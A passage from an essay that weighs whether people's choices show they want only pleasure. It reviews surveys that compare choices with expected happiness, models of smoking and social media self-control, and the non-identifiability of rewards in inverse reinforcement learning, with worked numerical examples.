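| Concert or a friend's birthday dinner | 78% | 15% happier at the concert, chose the dinner | 7% |
| Staying up with friends or going to bed | 77% | 17% happier going to bed, chose to stay up | 6% |
| More sleep or more pay | 75% | 23% happier with sleep, chose the pay | 1% |
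| Selective college or sociable college | 75% | 22% happier at the sociable one, chose the selective one | 3% |
| Interesting internship or useful one | 62% | 35% happier in the interesting one, chose the useful one | 3% |

The fruit scenario was a check on the method. A free apple and a free orange differ in little except enjoyment, so people's choices and happiness judgements should have agreed, and they mostly did. The few disagreements ran about equally in both directions, as careless mistakes would. In the other nine student scenarios, disagreements ran mostly in one direction. In all seven scenarios where one option left people with more money, they favoured that option more when choosing than when judging which option would make them happier.

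### What an agreement rate can show

Some of the 83% agreement rate, which seems close to premise 1, would occur by chance. In the telephone survey, 75% of people chose the job with more sleep and 81% expected to be happier in it. If those answers had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.19). They actually matched 92% of the time, so choice and expected happiness are closely linked, though the raw figure overstates how closely.

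Most of the Denver and Cornell participants gave conflicting answers in at least one scenario, so the 83% figure does not mean that 83% of people choose only for happiness. Very few participants gave conflicting answers in half or more of the scenarios.

The larger problem is that two different theories predict a high rate. If people want only pleasure, their choices will follow expected happiness. The same will mostly be true if they also want friends, a sense of purpose and a decent income, because these things usually come together. A woman who takes a well-paid job with good colleagues and work she believes in gets all of them, and nobody can tell from her decision which one she wanted. (The section on two value functions that fit the same behaviour gives the formal version.) Her choice becomes informative when she has to give up one of these goods to get another.

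How often people's choices conflict with their expected happiness in a survey depends on how the questions are written. In a scenario that Benjamin and colleagues wrote, a painter enjoys two styles equally. One will bring fame after death, while the other pays better now but leaves no lasting mark. Some Denver participants faced this choice three times with different pay. Among those who responded consistently to the changes in pay, 22% chose against their expected happiness at one or more levels of pay, while an average of 12% did so at any single level. People who seem to choose purely for happiness may not have been offered a choice that sets it against their other aims.

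Adler and colleagues report an anonymous reviewer's analogy that casts doubt on whether people are pursuing happiness even when they choose the life they expect to be happier. If people were asked which of two lives they would choose and which would make them smile more, they would usually name the same life, but hardly anyone's main goal is to smile. They expect to smile because they would be getting what they want. Butler made much the same point about the pleasure of success.

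### The other aims

Benjamin and colleagues also had the students compare the options on eleven other points, including their family's happiness, their health, their social status, their control over their lives and their sense of purpose, to find out what else influenced their choices. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in the students' choices within each scenario. The other eleven points together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. This is good evidence for part of premise 1, since the students' own happiness predicted their choices better than the other eleven points combined.

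But the other aims still mattered when expected happiness was the same. A sense of purpose mattered most among them, with about a quarter of the weight of happiness, followed by control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. Imprecise happiness ratings could explain this, because the other ratings might pick up happiness that they missed. To correct for this, the researchers surveyed 230 students twice and estimated the size of the errors. After the correction, the weight of happiness rose, but these four aims kept theirs.

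The other aims also mattered most in important decisions, where they most weaken the case for hedonism. They added almost nothing to predictions of which fruit people would choose, but for the internships they raised the explained variation from 24% to 37%. The four scenarios modelled on students' important decisions were among those that happiness predicted worst. Most choices in life are probably more like the fruit, so an observer who recorded everything a person did for a year would repeatedly see premise 1 confirmed, but going on the drip for ever is much more like choosing a career.

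### Can the hedonist explain the disagreements?

A hedonist may answer that people are bad at predicting their feelings. *Ecological Engineering* says that people don't realise how quickly they get used to changes, and takes their strong preference for income as evidence that they expect it to make them happier. Both points may often be right, but bad forecasting can't explain these disagreements, because Benjamin and colleagues compared choices with the happiness people *expected*. A man who wrongly believes that a pay rise will delight him will choose the rise and also predict more happiness from it, so his choice will match his prediction. The students who chose the $140,000 job expected to be happier in the other one, so they had not overrated what money would do for them. Their answers also suggest that people can prefer a higher income without expecting it to make them happier.

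Benjamin and colleagues asked the students whether any conflict between their choices and their expected happiness was a mistake, which is one possible explanation for it. Only 7% thought so, though 23% expected to regret a conflicting choice (the next section covers regretted choices).

The hedonist can also object that "happiness" means something too general, and that people really follow momentary pleasure. The students who would stay up with their friends despite expecting to be happier in bed look like good examples. But if momentary pleasure usually decided people's choices, their answers about feelings should match those choices better than their answers about life as a whole. In Denver they matched worse, with 17% of answers conflicting with choices when people judged how happy they would feel in a typical week and 11% when they judged their satisfaction with life. Among the Cornell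 students, the rate was 22% whether they judged the next few minutes or their whole lives.

The question about the next few minutes also helps answer a subtler objection. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who splits some money equally because she would feel responsible for an unfair division, though she would prefer that a third party give her all of it. A hedonist could say that Norma shares to avoid guilt, and that the students who went to their friend's birthday dinner did the same. If so, the guilt should appear in how they expected to feel just after choosing, but asking about that moment did not make choices and expected happiness match more often. A hedonist could instead say that people choose the option that is more pleasant to *think about*. None of these questions measured that, but this version of hedonism doesn't support the drip scenario.

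### Doctors choosing their training

The best reply is that purpose, status and a good career are means to later pleasure. A student may take the dull internship to be happier over the next thirty years. Many students explained their answers this way, citing a trade-off between short-lived happiness and long-term success. The internship result is also weaker than it looks, because about half the students were judging only the few minutes after the choice, before a dull internship could bring much benefit.

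In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same three colleagues tested this reply on a real decision. After medical school, most American graduates spend three to seven years training in a hospital post called a residency. Students rank the posts they interviewed for, hospitals rank the students, and a computer program matches the two lists in a way that gives students almost no reason to misreport their preferences. The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools just after the deadline for submitting rankings, before anyone knew the results.

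Each student rated their four favourite posts for expected happiness and for nine features, such as prestige, location and social life. For their top three, they also predicted their happiness in the first ten years of their career, in the rest of it, and after retirement. The researchers combined these predictions with expected happiness during the residency into one index, weighting the four periods to match the students' choices as closely as possible. This weighting settled any doubt about how much people care about the distant future in the hedonist's favour.

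Using the index for the whole of life helped very little in predicting students' choices. When two posts differed in expected happiness during the residency, the student had ranked the happier post higher 71% of the time. When they differed on the index, the figure was 69%. The index broke many ties, but in 28% of all pairs the student had ranked the lower-scoring post higher.

The gap between choice and expected happiness is clearest for prestige. Suppose two posts are equal in every other measured respect, but one scores 20 points higher out of 100 for prestige. The estimates imply that a student will choose the more prestigious one 62% of the time, but will expect to be happier there during the residency only 50% of the time. Including expected happiness in later periods raises the second figure to about 51%. How well a post suited the student's partner also counted for far more in the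 choice than in expected happiness, while social life counted for less.

Although happiness gave a poor account of what students cared about, it predicted which post a student preferred fairly well, for two reasons. In 16% of the pairs, one post was at least as good as the other on every feature, so almost any set of aims would have produced the same choice. Most of the good features also tended to occur together.

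These results don't completely rule out the possibility that the students were choosing for the sake of later pleasure. A single guess about one's happiness after retirement is crude, and in 64% of pairs the students expected no difference there. Only about 18% of the students who received the survey completed it. But the answers are probably biased in the hedonist's favour, because someone who has just reported a ranking is likely to justify it by rating the first choice as happier. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert in which social life mattered more to the happiness people experienced than to the happiness they had expected. The medical students already gave social life less weight in their choices than in their forecasts, so more accurate forecasts might have widened the gap between the two.

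### When happiness is part of the offer

Adler and colleagues specified how happy each life would be, so respondents didn't have to predict it. They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to compare pairs of lives, one better in happiness, life satisfaction or a sense that life is worthwhile, and the other better in income, physical health, family, career or education. In one pair, people were either satisfied with life but didn't have enough money to get by, or had enough money but were dissatisfied.

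About 60% preferred the life with greater well-being. If everyone cared only about their own happiness and accepted the descriptions, nearly everyone should have chosen the happier life whenever one was offered. In Britain, 77% chose life satisfaction over career success, but only 31% chose it over health. People also found happiness, in the sense of feeling good, more attractive than life satisfaction, although life satisfaction had matched choices better in Denver. The results probably differ because people count everything they value when they predict their satisfaction, but can't do so when the survey has already fixed the other goods.

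Some people may have chosen health because they didn't believe that anyone could be ill and happy, so Adler and colleagues also wrote longer descriptions. Michael is never ill but is grumpy and anxious, and rates his happiness at 4 out of 10. Justin has a chronic disease and moderate pain several times a day, but he is cheerful and rates his happiness at 8. With these descriptions, the share who preferred well-being to health rose to between 37% and 49% in Britain and between 46% and 56% in America, depending on the kind of well-being and the wording of the question. Disbelief therefore probably explains part of the preference for health, but many people still chose health. In a post for the London School of Economics, Dolan reported that only about 15% of people had doubted that such lives were credible. Dolan was inclined to agree that people shouldn't care about anything that doesn't contribute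 to their happiness, but the survey shows that many do.

Attachment to a familiar life may explain some of these answers, as it did with the experience machine. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people to choose between health and happiness. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. An unhappy person who turns down happiness because it is unfamiliar is still an exception to premise 1, though they may not have thought hard about what matters.

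As with the experience machine, a large enough gain in pleasure might change some of these choices. To find out, researchers would have to keep raising Justin's happiness and see who never switched.

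## Cigarettes and social media: when choices and stated wishes conflict

The happiness surveys count against the argument from behaviour only if people's reports about themselves deserve some trust. Under premise 2, those reports can't be trusted when they conflict with a person's choices. Cigarettes and social media are good tests of this premise because huge numbers of people use them heavily while saying they would rather use them less. About two-thirds of adult smokers in England would like to give up, as Leicester and Levell note in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being* (2016).

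### From purchases to preferences

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that didn't rely on utility, a quantity of satisfaction that economists had assumed but couldn't measure. He assumed only that shoppers choose consistently. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she won't buy B on another day when she could have afforded A. An economist who sees enough of her purchases at different prices can then work out how she ranks the baskets and predict what she will buy next. Samuelson later named this approach revealed preference. The ranking doesn't show whether the shopper enjoys her purchases or approves of them. Premise 2 adds that the ranking is what she really wants, even when she says otherwise.

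Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that people sometimes choose for reasons other than their preferences. In his example, police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose they both stay silent because they think it wrong to betray a partner. An observer who goes by choices alone would conclude that each man prefers a longer sentence. One could answer that each prefers loyalty to freedom, but then the observer can't infer from his silence what would please him. Sen thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning about people by talking to them, and underestimated that of inferring preferences from behaviour.

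The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that a choice shows a preference only together with what the chooser believes. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. The usual way to find out what people believe is to ask them, and an observer who throws out everything people say will often misread what they do. (Inferring beliefs and preferences together from behaviour alone leads to a problem that the next section examines.)

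### One smoker, three explanations

Suppose Carol smokes twenty cigarettes a day. In January she tells her sister she will stop by Easter, but at Easter she is still smoking. She cuts down a little when the tax on cigarettes goes up. She no longer keeps spare packets in the house, but one night, after standing outside a pub with friends who smoke, she buys a packet on the way home.

Becker and Murphy (1988) explained this kind of behaviour as sensible planning, in what economists call the theory of rational addiction. Smoking builds up a stock of addiction, which lowers the smoker's well-being in general but makes the next cigarette more worth having. In the version that Leicester and Levell set out,

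next stock = (1 − *d*) × (present stock + cigarettes smoked),

where *d* is the share that wears off in each period. If a fifth wears off every day, twenty cigarettes a day keep Carol's stock at 80. If she stops, it falls to 64 the next day and below 10 after ten days. According to the theory, she foresees all this and picks the path that is best for her over time. The theory can explain why addicts go on binges, why they often give up abruptly, and why a lasting price rise affects them more than a temporary one. Smokers do look ahead to some extent. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports strong evidence that consumption drops once legislators have announced a tax rise, before the tax takes effect.

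Carol's promise to her sister is harder to explain. She may regret having started because she misjudged how easily she would get hooked, or she may wish she were a non-smoker but not enough to go through withdrawal. Leicester and Levell think adding factors like these explains regret, but doesn't clearly explain why people plan to give up and then fail. The lack of spare packets is also odd, since a rational addict who wanted to smoke less would just smoke less.

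Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi kept the stock of addiction but gave the smoker a bias towards the present. She multiplies the value of everything that happens after today by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. Suppose β is 0.5, and a cigarette gives Carol 6 units of pleasure at once but does 10 units of harm to her health later. Tonight, both effects of tomorrow's cigarette lie in the future, so she values it at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 and plans not to smoke it. Tomorrow, she values it at 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 and smokes it. If a tax takes away another 2 units immediately, the total falls to −1 and she keeps to her plan. The tax leaves her better off by the standards she had the night before. A rational addict smokes only if the pleasure outweighs the whole harm, say 12 units against 10. A tax of 3 would stop her too, but it would leave her 2 units worse off.

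*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) presents a model in which some purchases are not really decisions. It assumes that addicts often use the drug by mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they understand this and try to manage it. In this model, the smell of smoke outside the pub can put Carol in a state where she will smoke whatever her preferences are. She knows this, so she keeps no cigarettes at home.

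| | Why Carol bought the packet after the pub | What a higher tax does to her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | It was her best choice, given her stock of addiction | Makes her worse off |
| Present bias | Tonight's pleasure outweighed a discounted future | Makes her better off, if she knows about her bias |
| Cue-triggered mistake | A cue overrode her preferences | Makes her worse off, because she pays more for the same mistake |

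All three explanations fit her purchases over the year, including the small drop after the tax rise, but only the first supports premise 2 without qualification.

### Whether smokers feel better when cigarettes cost more

Since smokers' purchases couldn't settle the matter, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, used surveys in which people rated their own happiness. The data covered the United States from 1973 to 1998 and Canada from 1985 to 1998, when states and provinces were changing their cigarette taxes at different times. They couldn't simply compare smokers before and after a tax rise, because the tax makes some people quit. Instead, they estimated how likely each person was to smoke from age, income, education and similar facts, then checked whether taxes affected the happiness of likely smokers differently from that of everyone else.

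Each extra cent of cigarette tax reduced the share of likely smokers who were unhappy by about 0.16 percentage points in the United States and 0.05 in Canada, and allowing for taxes on beer and petrol made little difference. But these effects are implausibly large. In the American data, a 50-cent tax reduced unhappiness among likely smokers as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top. Extrapolating further, Gruber and Mullainathan calculate that a 60% cut in smoking would eliminate unhappiness among American smokers. That is not credible, so their result indicates at best the direction of the effect.

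Even the direction is in dispute. Leicester and Levell, who followed the same British people from 1991 to 2008, also found that tax rises improved the well-being of likely smokers relative to other people, though only modestly. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, analysed answers from 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions and found the opposite. Higher prices made likely smokers less satisfied with their lives, including those who wanted to give up. Bans on smoking in places such as bars and workplaces, however, made the smokers who wanted to give up *more* satisfied. This is what Bernheim and Rangel's model predicts, since a ban removes the cue and a tax doesn't. (Leicester and Levell found no such benefit from the British bans.)

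The European result on bans matters for premise 2 whichever theory of addiction is right. If the wish to quit were only talk, it shouldn't predict which smokers feel better when the law stops them from smoking. The argument from behaviour needs evidence that people's choices follow their pleasure, and most of that evidence also comes from what people say about how they feel. A strict believer in premise 2 who dismisses reports of life satisfaction as more talk would therefore have to dismiss most of that evidence too.

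### Paying to use social media less

Researchers have observed social media users acting on their stated wishes. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Randomly chosen participants could use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and mostly couldn't be overridden on the spot. Of these, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, although nobody paid them to do so. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

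In a separate part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. The researchers put both results into a model and estimated that people would use these apps 31% less, or 48 minutes a day less, if they had no self-control problems. The effect of the limits was measured directly, but the 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The volunteers were also not typical Americans.

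Setting a limit was a choice, just as scrolling was, and premise 2 gives no reason to favour the scrolling when the two conflict. Participants without limits predicted their future use quite accurately, underestimating it by only about 4%. The people who set limits therefore probably had a fair idea of what they would otherwise do, and they took steps to prevent it. This weighs against the reply a defender might make, that they had forgotten how enjoyable the next evening's scrolling would be.

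Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress in *Digital addiction* that people differ a great deal. Poor self-control added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 for 13%. About 42% had no wish to change how much they used their phones. The researchers also warn that overuse doesn't make a product harmful overall. They value the yearly loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion in the United States, and cite estimates that single platforms are worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to their users. Most of people's time on social media may therefore be time they want to spend there. Cutting down improved people's concentration but had no clear effect on how happy they felt, so the wish to use social media less may not have been a wish for more pleasure.

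People can also use a platform with perfect self-control and still wish it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) used experiments with college students and real payments to measure what TikTok and Instagram were worth to their users. Both had positive value by the standard method, which assumes that everyone else stays on the platform. The value turned negative once the researchers accounted for the harm that a popular platform does to people who aren't on it. Many active users would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave.

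These answers are consistent. Suppose a student values a world without TikTok at 0, one where everyone uses it at −10, and one where everyone but her uses it at −50. She would have to be paid at least 40 to quit by herself, but would pay up to 10 for everyone to quit. Her daily use shows only that she would rather be on TikTok than be left out. Similarly, a man who went on the drip because all his friends already had would not have shown that he preferred a world where everyone is on it.

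### Two selves and one record of clicks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how even a platform that cared only about its users could misread what they want. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping that someone would take it away.

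In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The platform shows one item after another. With probability *p* an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average, the reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items, and the impulsive self then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives

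items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the reflective self = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

With *v* at 2 and *W* at 1, two different changes to the feed have the same effect on use:

| | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Feed that stays interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Feed that is harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

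A platform that measures only the length of visits would count the two changes as equally successful. If it then made the feed harder to put down, the expected value would fall below zero and the user would stop opening the app. To an observer, one of the platform's most devoted users would seem to have quit suddenly for no reason.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective self is the real one. Someone who sided with the impulsive self would see nothing wrong with the third feed. But the model does show that if people are divided in this way, the length of a visit is poor evidence of how much they value it. Repeated visits are better evidence. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps coming back expects to get something out of it.

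The companies that run real platforms may also have worse motives than the host with the crisps. In March 2026 Meta and Google lost a US case over whether they had deliberately designed addictive platforms.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm showed users with what those users said they wanted. The algorithm ranks tweets by how likely a user is to reply, share or linger. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated each tweet without being told which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

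Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those tweets were much angrier than the political tweets in the other list. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so the algorithm was increasing use partly by showing people political tweets they said they didn't want.

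Some kinds of online behaviour fit people's stated values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. The posts they liked or shared, and those from accounts they followed, mostly matched their stated values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats ran slightly against their values, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin, since only 149 people did anything in the following day that the researchers could analyse. Still, anyone who infers what people want from their behaviour has to decide which behaviour to count, and an angry reply seems a poor sign that someone wants more posts like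 the one that provoked it.

### When behaviour is the better witness

What people say can be just as misleading. Leicester and Levell mention the possibility that smokers say they want to quit because it is the respectable answer. Gruber and Mullainathan cite a survey in which 56% of American high-school seniors who smoked said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had stopped. Among those who smoked more than a packet a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were still smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to carry on. These heavier smokers may have sincerely wanted to stop, but their expectations barely predicted whether they would.

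Milli and colleagues found a subtler case. Americans generally say that social media shouldn't promote hostile content. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets that each user rated highest, it was less angry than Twitter's and contained less hostility. But nearly all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the user's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The general principle flattered people more than their ratings of particular tweets did. (The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce.)

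Sometimes a person's actions are better than their principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and sets out to do it, but then lies to protect him. Huck thinks he has been weak. Most readers, and philosophers such as Nomy Arpaly, think his behaviour reflects what he cares about better than the opinions he grew up with do. A defender of the drip could say that people who refuse it are like Huck, repeating a respectable principle about hard work and real life while their daily choices show that they care more about pleasure.

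### What a fair rule would need

To decide between Carol and Huck, an observer would first have to check that the choice and the statement are about the same options. The student who uses TikTok but wishes it didn't exist is not mistaken in the choice or the wish, because these concern different options. The observer would also have to know what the person believed at the time.

To judge whether a choice or a stated wish is mistaken, an observer needs signs of error that don't depend on disliking the result. Bernheim and Rangel's cues are a good example. If Carol buys cigarettes only when she can smell smoke, although they are just as pleasant and harmful at other times, her purchase is suspect. Stated wishes are suspect too if people stop saying they want to quit once the survey is anonymous, or change their answer when the wording changes. A wish deserves more weight if the person gives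 something up for it, or still holds it after experiencing both options. Participants who set limits on their phones and kept them for twelve weeks gave good evidence of both.

No test of this kind will settle every case. In the example with β, Carol values the cigarette at −2 one evening and at 1 the next day, and she makes no error of fact or arithmetic either time. Whether her plan or her choice in the moment should count is partly a question about what matters in a life, and an observer can't answer it by collecting more records of what she buys.

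The refusal of the drip does only moderately well by these standards, because saying no requires no sacrifice and nobody has tried the drip. Scrolling and smoking do worse. They are choices about things other than the drip, often made under the influence of cues, and many people pay to escape them. People also plan calmly for pleasure, for instance when they save up for a holiday, and those choices meet every standard. They show that people want pleasure, which nobody in this dispute denies. Anyone defending the claim that people want pleasure above all still needs a clear case of someone who calmly and knowingly gave up everything else for it.

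## Two value functions that fit the same behaviour

Suppose every recorded choice was calm and well informed, and free of addiction, haste or nearby temptation. Each choice then shows a real preference, so premise 2 holds. The defender still needs premise 3, which says that what ordinary choices show carries over to new situations. Research on programs that learn from behaviour shows that premise 3 fails unless something besides ordinary choices supports it.

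### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward that would explain a given behaviour. Most learning programs do the reverse, starting with a reward and working out how to behave. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

The method can work very well in familiar conditions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the method's largest published use, a Google Maps model fitted to 110 million trips. The model estimated how travellers weigh traffic and distance against factors such as hills and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

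But Ng and Russell also found that a large set of different rewards will explain any given behaviour. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything. If nothing is better than anything else, no action is a mistake, so this reward fits whatever the person does. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that makes the observed behaviour most clearly better than the alternatives. This rules out silly answers like the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb and may not pick the true reward.

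Researchers can also rule out the zero reward by assuming that people choose with some noise, usually taking the better option and sometimes the worse one. Someone to whom everything was worth zero would then choose at random, which people plainly don't. A more serious problem remains, which a small example can show.

### Dinner, television and the drip

Let each option have two features, its pleasure *p* and its contact with reality *c*. Dinner with friends is (6, 5) and an evening alone with the television is (4, 3). In this example the two always go together in ordinary life, with *c* = *p* − 1. Two observers propose different value functions for the same person:

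A = *p*

B = *p* + 2*c*

According to A, the person cares only about pleasure. According to B, contact with reality matters twice as much, unit for unit. Both observers use the standard formula for noisy choice, in which the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(*x*) − V(*y*)))).

Here V is the value function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (This β is unrelated to the one in the smoking example.) The observer who believes A sets β to 1, and the one who believes B sets it to 1/3.

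Under A, dinner scores 6 and television 4, a gap of 2. Under B, they score 16 and 10, a gap of 6, which a β of 1/3 reduces to 2. Either way, the person chooses dinner with probability 0.88. A and B also predict the same probabilities for every other ordinary pair, because when *c* = *p* − 1, B equals 3*p* − 2. Gaps under B are therefore three times as large as gaps under A, and the β of 1/3 cancels the difference.

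Each choice is equally probable under A and B, so an observer who starts out thinking the two functions equally likely will still think so after watching a million choices.

The observer can't measure β separately from the value function, because the units of value are arbitrary. Dividing B by 3 gives (*p* + 2*c*)/3, which ranks everything as B does and fits the same choices with β at 1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, lists this as a standard ambiguity, because a rescaled reward fits equally well once the noise is rescaled to match.

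Many other value functions fit this behaviour as well as A and B do. A person who cares only about *c*, and not about pleasure, would choose dinner over television by 5 to 3, which is again a gap of 2. Someone who slightly dislikes reality and follows *p* − 0.5*c* with β at 2 would also choose dinner. This record is therefore no better evidence that people want only pleasure than that they want only reality.

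The two functions give the same predictions for every evening of the person's life, but opposite predictions when a drip at (10, 0) is added. Under A, the drip has a value of 10 and dinner 6, and the person takes the drip with probability 0.98. Under B, the drip has a value of 10 and dinner 16, and that probability is 0.12.

As with the experience machine, enough pleasure can lead someone who also values reality to choose the drip. Even under B, the drip at (100, 0) scores 100, while dinner scores 16. But if no ordinary pleasure goes above 10, then a third function, C, also fits every ordinary choice. C is the same as B except that pleasure beyond 10 adds nothing.

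| Chance of choosing this over dinner | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television (4, 3) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Drip (10, 0) | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Stronger drip (100, 0) | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.12 |

Ordinary choices therefore don't show whether enough pleasure can outweigh everything else. Defenders of the drip usually assume it can, without saying so, when they treat "the greatest pleasure" as something people would ultimately have to prefer.

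Real options don't always satisfy *c* = *p* − 1. An escapist novel, for example, might be (5, 1). Choosing between the novel and the television, a person following A would pick the novel with probability 0.73, and a person following B would do so with probability 0.27. A few dozen such choices would give a good idea of which function was right. Surveys in which people choose between happiness and other goods are therefore more informative than a much longer record of pleasant dinners. Such choices still can't distinguish B from C, because those two functions differ only for pleasures greater than anyone has had.

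### What a change of surroundings reveals

Most human behaviour is a series of steps, which leaves more room for error when inferring what people value. Suppose a woman walks to a café every morning and drinks a coffee. One reward function assigns −1 to the walk and 6 to the coffee. Another assigns 5 to the walk, 0 to the coffee, and −6 to leaving an open café without having any. Both give the outing a total of 5 and predict that she will drink the coffee. If the café shuts down, she will stay at home if she wanted the coffee, but still walk there if she wanted the walk.

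Rawat and Rust give the general rule for building such pairs, which goes back to work from 1999. The rule starts with any reward function and assigns an arbitrary number to every situation. Whenever the person moves, it adds the (discounted) number for the situation they reach and subtracts the number for the one they leave. In the café example, the number is 6 for being in the café and 0 for everywhere else. Behaviour stays the same as long as actions keep their usual consequences, but may change if those consequences change. Rawat and Rust also mention a simpler method, scoring each action by the logarithm of how often the person does it, which fits the record perfectly but doesn't explain any of the behaviour.

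*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity is a property of the model itself. If two rewards produce exactly the same distribution of behaviour, no method that uses only the behaviour can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version for noisy choosers in a fixed environment. Observers can recover the reward only up to adjustments of the café kind and arbitrary changes to events that never happen under the observed behaviour. The drip is such an event, so an observer could set its value in function A to −1,000 or +1,000,000 without making the fit any worse.

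Rawat and Rust report that certain questions about new circumstances have the same answer under every reward that fits the behaviour. In the dinner example, A, B and C make the same prediction about tomorrow evening if tomorrow is an ordinary day. A machine with the wrong function could therefore plan someone's evenings for years and please them, but its success would not be evidence that it was right about the drip.

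A second environment can also help distinguish A from B. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observers can recover a reward, up to a constant, if they watch the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The proof also assumes that the person chooses well in both environments, apart from noise of a known kind. For A and B, the second environment would have to let the person choose between pleasure and reality. The next section covers how to choose questions that do this.

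That is a lot to assume, because people act on beliefs that an observer can't see and under constraints that may be missing from the record. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the example of a program that infers a preference for staying at home when the real reason is childcare. Unseen beliefs can make behaviour hard to predict even when the goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Observers know its goal and know that it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments in ordinary patients. They want to predict which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug.

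Everything the observers have seen fits two different causal models, which imply opposite choices of treatment. On a scale from −1 to 1, the behaviour narrows the advantage the system assigns to one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8, which doesn't settle which treatment is better. In general, observers are more likely to rule out a decision if the new condition was already common in the record, but the record contains no cases of the drip.

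Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about distorted experience. Suppose a diner recognises 90% of good meals as good but also mistakes 30% of bad meals for good ones. At a restaurant where half the meals are good, he will think that 60% are (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). If he learns from experience in the way the theorem assumes, he will choose restaurants exactly as an accurate diner would if 60% of that restaurant's meals really were good. Someone who sees only where he eats can only guess which kind of diner he is, however long they watch.

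Biechy and colleagues show that intervening can sometimes tell the two explanations apart. If the kitchen deliberately serves a run of bad meals, a diner who judges them accurately will go elsewhere, while one who explains away whatever contradicts his opinion will keep coming back. This works for confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the person already believes, but it can fail when the distortion is fixed. It is still unknown whether observers could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

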